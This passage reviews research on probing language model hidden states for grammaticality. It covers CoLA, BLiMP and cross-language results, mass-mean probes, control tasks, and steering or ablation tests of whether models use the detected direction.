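Randomly damaging a sentence sometimes leaves it grammatical, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 judge 5,000 originals and 5,000 damaged copies. It accepted 93.72% of the originals and rejected 93.72% of the copies. The two figures would match only by coincidence if the model judged each sentence separately, but they would have to match if it picked the better sentence of each pair. In that case, the check would show that the copies are nearly always worse than the originals, not that they are ungrammatical.

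The probe is a logistic regression on the model's state at the last token:

P(grammatical) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers that makes up the state, w is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a constant. For Gemma-2-9B, a Google model with nine billion parameters, the probe has 3,584 weights.

The researchers trained a probe on each layer of six base models (models without chat training). They used a fifth of the ordinary and damaged sentences to choose the best layer, usually one near the middle of the network. They did not use CoLA's labels to train the probes or choose the layer.

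### The CoLA scores

This table gives 95% confidence intervals for the AUC. String probability here means the average log-probability per token.

| Model | CoLA, string probability | CoLA, probe | SyntaxGym, string probability | SyntaxGym, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.67–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.50–0.55 | 0.66–0.70 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.68–0.70 | 0.81–0.82 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.61–0.66 |
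| Gemma-2-2B | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.59–0.64 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.62–0.65 | 0.79–0.81 | 0.49–0.54 | 0.67–0.71 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.67–0.69 | 0.78–0.80 | 0.51–0.55 | 0.60–0.65 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.68–0.70 | 0.74–0.76 | 0.52–0.56 | 0.55–0.60 |

The probe beats string probability on CoLA in every model, by about 0.06 to 0.17. (The two Gemma models have identical intervals for string probability on both tests, which may be a copying error.)

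If the scores of good and bad sentences follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.80 corresponds to an MCC of about 0.42 at the best cut-off. That is higher than the 0.341 of the best classifier from 2018, even though that classifier was trained on CoLA, and roughly halfway between string probability (about 0.27) and fine-tuned BERT (0.58). The comparison is rough because the newer models are much larger and were trained on trillions of tokens. Language models can also exceed an AUC of 0.82, as GPT-4o-mini reached 0.928 on CoLA's in-domain development sentences when researchers had it compare them in a tournament.

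### What the damaged sentences taught the probe

The program never changed the form of a word, so the training data contained few agreement errors. A deletion can produce one by accident, as when "The sound of bells is" becomes "The bells is". Still, Gemma-2-9B's probe reached an AUC of 0.96 on BLiMP's determiner-noun agreement and 0.86 on subject-verb agreement. A probe that had learned only to detect scrambled words could not have done this. Gemma's probe did worse on islands (0.72), quantifiers (0.68) and ellipsis (0.67).

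Probes trained on BLiMP's subtler contrasts easily recognized the crudely damaged sentences, with an AUC of 0.97 or 0.98, but probes trained on the damaged sentences reached only 0.71 to 0.79 on BLiMP. Because a probe trained on crude damage misses some of the subtler contrasts, its CoLA score may understate how much information the model's states contain about linguists' examples.

Inserting random words also makes a sentence's meaning strange, so the probe might have learned to detect nonsense instead of bad grammar. Wang and colleagues checked this with pairs of grammatical sentences that differ in plausibility, such as "The actor won the award" and "The actor won the battle". The probe did worse than string probability at picking the plausible sentence. This low score is some evidence that the probe tracks grammar, because a measure of grammar should not favor the more plausible of two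 grammatical sentences.

The probe's scores also differ from string probability. On CoLA, the correlation between the two rankings ranged from 0.34 to 0.47, depending on the model. Adding the sentence's log-probability to the probe's input did not consistently help. The probe may still use likelihood, since the states already contain a lot of information about it. It may use that information to correct for how likely a sentence's message is.

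### Two measures, two winners

Pair accuracy and AUC can favor different methods on the same sentences, as these results for Gemma-2-9B show:

| Test | Pair accuracy, probability | Pair accuracy, probe | AUC, probability | AUC, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch minimal pairs | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| BLiMP, reflexive agreement | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| BLiMP, ellipsis | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.59 | 0.67 |
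| BLiMP, subject-verb agreement | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| BLiMP, argument structure | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.80 |

On the Dutch pairs, string probability has slightly higher pair accuracy than the probe, but the probe has a clearly higher AUC. Pairing helps string probability a great deal because both sentences in a pair have much the same message. It helps the probe less because the probe's scores depend less on the message. AUC is the more relevant measure for a task like CoLA, where each sentence is judged on its own.

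A probe that had learned only to discount the message would rank well-matched pairs no better than string probability does. On subject-verb agreement, where the pairs are closely matched, the probe's pair accuracy was 12 points higher than string probability's, so it must be using something else in the model's states. On reflexives and the Dutch pairs, it did no better than string probability.

### Li and Kim's mass-mean probe

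Even a linear probe searches for the weights that best separate its training sentences, so some of its success may come from the search. Li and Kim used a simpler method, called a mass-mean probe, which only calculates two averages:

θ = (mean state of good sentences) − (mean state of bad sentences)

g(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ·(x − c))

Here x is the state of a new sentence and c is the average state. The probe accepts the sentence if g(x) is above 0.5.

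Suppose each state has only two numbers, and that good sentences average (3, 1) and bad ones (1, 1). Then θ is (2, 0) and c is (2, 1). A sentence with state (2.5, 4) gets 2 × 0.5 + 0 × 3 = 1, so g is 0.73 and the probe accepts it. The second number has no effect because its average is the same in both groups. If it reflected length and the bad sentences were longer on average, length would affect g too.

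Li and Kim fitted this probe to the LI-Adger sentences, which come from linguists' publications, and tested it on all 67 of BLiMP's sets. They counted the probe as successful on a set only if it did better than probes fitted to shuffled labels. Across the 25 models, the probe succeeded on anywhere from 13.4% of the sets for Pythia-14m, which has only 14 million parameters, to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B.

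A probe can beat shuffled labels and still make many errors, so a success rate of 94% is less impressive than it sounds. In a later experiment, successful English probes classified only about 67% of sentences correctly on average, even in the five models with the strongest results. Li and Kim point out that, unlike Wang and colleagues, they didn't choose the best layer for each model, and that they wanted a simple probe more than a high score.

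They also used the probe to rank BLiMP's pairs. In small models it was up to 13.4 points less accurate than string probability, but in some of the larger ones it was up to 6.9 points more accurate. The probe did better on some sets of pairs in nearly every model, and string probability did better on others, so the two methods evidently detect somewhat different things.

### From one construction to another

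If the probe had learned a separate cue for each construction, it would fail on constructions it hadn't trained on. Li and Kim fitted a probe to each of 40 BLiMP sets and tested each probe on all 40. They did this just before the critical word, at that word, and at the end of the sentence.

The sentences "These casseroles disgust Kayla" and "\*These casseroles disgusts Kayla" are identical through "casseroles", so a probe that distinguished them at that word would have to be using something other than grammar. The probes did not distinguish such pairs there, but they did at the critical word (here, the verb) and at the end of the sentence.

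The probes also transferred between constructions. Excluding tests on the phenomenon a probe was trained on lowered the success rate by only about four points at the critical word and two at the end. Probes were more accurate on the phenomenon they had trained on, by 14% at the critical word and nearly 7% at the end. A probe trained on agreement errors can therefore detect an island violation, but it is more accurate on other agreement errors. CoLA classifiers have a similar advantage on sentences from publications they saw in training.

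### Breaking the link with probability

Good sentences tend to be more probable than bad ones, so a mass-mean probe could simply point from improbable sentences toward probable ones. To test this, Li and Kim took good training sentences from the least probable 20% and bad ones from the most probable 20%, so that a probe relying on probability would learn the wrong direction.

Accuracy fell by at most 3.2 points in any model and rose in some. Choosing sentences that strengthened the usual relationship also made little difference. This test gives better evidence than a weak correlation between probe scores and probability, because it changes the probe's training data.

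Li and Kim ran similar checks for other influences on human judgments, including plausibility, truth and how easy a sentence is to picture. Probes fitted to grammatical contrasts succeeded on 11.2% of the tests for these properties, compared with 55.9% of the tests for grammar.

They then removed the overlap. If φ is the direction for one of these other properties, the corrected probe is

θ′ = θ − [(θ·φ) / (φ·φ)] φ

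This subtracts the part of θ that lies along φ. The corrected probes detected bad sentences about as well as before, but when Li and Kim instead subtracted the average direction of 26 other grammar probes, performance fell to chance. Grammar probes fitted to different constructions therefore have a lot in common that they don't share with probes for plausibility or truth.

### Transfer to other languages

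Wang and colleagues tested their English-trained probes on six other languages, again without any new labels. The table gives 95% intervals for the AUC in the smallest model and in the one that transferred best:

| Language | Llama-3.2-1B, probability | Llama-3.2-1B, probe | Gemma-2-9B, probability | Gemma-2-9B, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.61–0.63 | 0.67–0.69 | 0.65–0.67 | 0.82–0.84 |
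| Dutch | 0.57–0.59 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.62–0.63 | 0.73–0.74 |
| Italian | 0.56–0.59 | 0.57–0.61 | 0.54–0.58 | 0.69–0.72 |
| Russian | 0.43–0.45 | 0.58–0.60 | 0.46–0.48 | 0.64–0.66 |
| Japanese | 0.55–0.58 | 0.55–0.59 | 0.58–0.61 | 0.68–0.71 |
| Chinese | 0.55–0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57–0.58 | 0.67 |

The high Swedish score is the least surprising, because the probe had trained on English sentences with almost the same kinds of errors. The errors in the Swedish test, ScaLA, come from deleting a word or swapping two adjacent words. Italian is a harder test, since its sentences come from linguists, as CoLA's do. On the Italian test, Gemma-2-9B's probe beat string probability by about 0.15, but Llama-3.2-1B's had no clear advantage.

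Transfer between the other six languages was much weaker. Llama-3.2-1B's probes scored between 0.49 and 0.60 when trained on one and tested on another. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that the model's states are organized mainly around English. But the training data also differed, because these probes learned from existing benchmarks instead of damaged text. More than 80% of the Italian and Japanese sentences are acceptable, which leaves few unacceptable ones to learn from.

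Li and Kim found a similar difference between models. They fitted probes to English sentences and tested them on German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin Chinese. On two Llama models, these probes did nearly as well as probes fitted to the test language, but on OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B they did far worse. So only some models learn a direction that works across languages. These tests also extend research beyond English and BERT. In *The Grammar of Transformers*, Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda (2026) reviewed 337 articles on syntax in language models and found too much focus on both.

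### How far this answers the inflation worry

The argument that CoLA scores are inflated depends on CoLA's labels teaching a classifier some of the contrasts in the test. Wang and colleagues' probe was never trained on those labels. It was trained on far more labels than CoLA has, but they only marked which sentences a program had damaged. A classifier could not learn from shuffled newspaper sentences that "Betsy buttered at the toast" is unacceptable, so the probe's success on CoLA must depend largely on distinctions the model had already learned in pretraining.

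This doesn't show how much of fine-tuned BERT's score came from the labels, because BERT is a different network and fine-tuning changes its weights. A more direct test would train two probes on one frozen network, one using damaged text and the other using CoLA, and compare them on sentences from familiar and unfamiliar publications. If CoLA training helped much more on the familiar publications, the extra gain would be a fair estimate of the inflation.

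The models' pretraining data may also have included linguistics textbooks, or CoLA itself. Li and Kim avoided chat models partly for this reason, though they acknowledge that any model's pretraining text may discuss grammaticality. This is a smaller problem for Wang and colleagues' probe than for a chat model that answers questions, because a memorized star marking a sentence as unacceptable would help the probe only if the model represented it in the same way as the damage in the newspaper sentences used to train the probe.

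### Information the network may not use

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with parts of speech. They gave every word a random tag, the same one each time the word occurred, so that a probe could get the tags right only by memorizing them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task:

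| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes are equally accurate on the real tags, but the neural network could have memorized most of them. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticizes the control task as too artificial because a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control task.

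Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to apply control tasks to properties of whole sentences, such as grammaticality. Li and Kim's shuffled labels are the nearest equivalent, but they are a weaker check on memorization. Memorizing the tags of words helps a probe on new text because words recur, but memorizing the label of one sentence helps little with another. The two grammaticality studies have better evidence against memorization, since their probes are simple and do well on test sentences very different from the training sentences.

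A model may not use the information a probe finds in it. Agarwal, Jian and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes*, trained probes on 32 open models to recover sentence structure, meaning which word depends on which. Models with more accurate probes did not score reliably higher on BLiMP. In three of four difficult sets of sentence pairs, whether the probe found the crucial link matched whether the model got the pair right only 40% to 60% of the time in most models.

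Wang and colleagues' results show a similar mismatch. On BLiMP, the Gemma models have the lowest pair accuracy when scored by string probability (75%) but the highest when scored with a probe (86% to 88%). OLMo-3-7B is among the best by string probability (79%) but the worst with a probe (about 80%). Six models are too few for a firm conclusion, but a model's states can evidently contain a distinction that has little effect on its probabilities.

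Researchers can test whether a model uses a direction by changing its states while it runs. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026), which studies how models represent the language they are writing in, describes two ways. If d is the direction, scaled to length 1, and μ is the average state, then

Steering: h′ = h + αd

Ablation: h′ = h − [(h − μ)·d] d

Steering pushes the state along the direction by an amount α, and ablation removes the state's variation along that direction. The researchers also push the state by the same amount in random directions, to check whether any disturbance would have the same effect.

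Such experiments have had mixed results. Belinkov describes one in which Giulianelli and colleagues (2018) used a probe for subject-verb agreement to adjust a language model's states, which made the model better at agreement. Elazar and colleagues (2021) removed properties such as part of speech from a model's states and found that removing a property that probes detected accurately did not necessarily make word prediction much worse. In *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026) shifted which sentence structures a model preferred by changing the direction for verb bias, a verb's tendency to appear in one structure rather than another. But they also found that the model's states encoded error signals that had no causal role in its output.

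Li and Kim leave causal tests of grammaticality to future work. One test would ablate their probe's direction and measure pair accuracy again. If the model uses the direction, its preference for "These casseroles disgust Kayla" over "\*These casseroles disgusts Kayla" should shrink more than after a random change of the same size, while its preference for plausible sentences should stay about the same. Steering the model toward the ungrammatical side of the direction should make it write more grammatical errors.

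A model could plausibly benefit from using such a direction. Li and Kim mention a proposal that models learn to represent truth because true statements tend to appear near other true ones. If errors cluster in the same way, a model that tracks them could better predict a careless writer's next words. Researchers could check this in models whose training text is public, such as the OLMo series.
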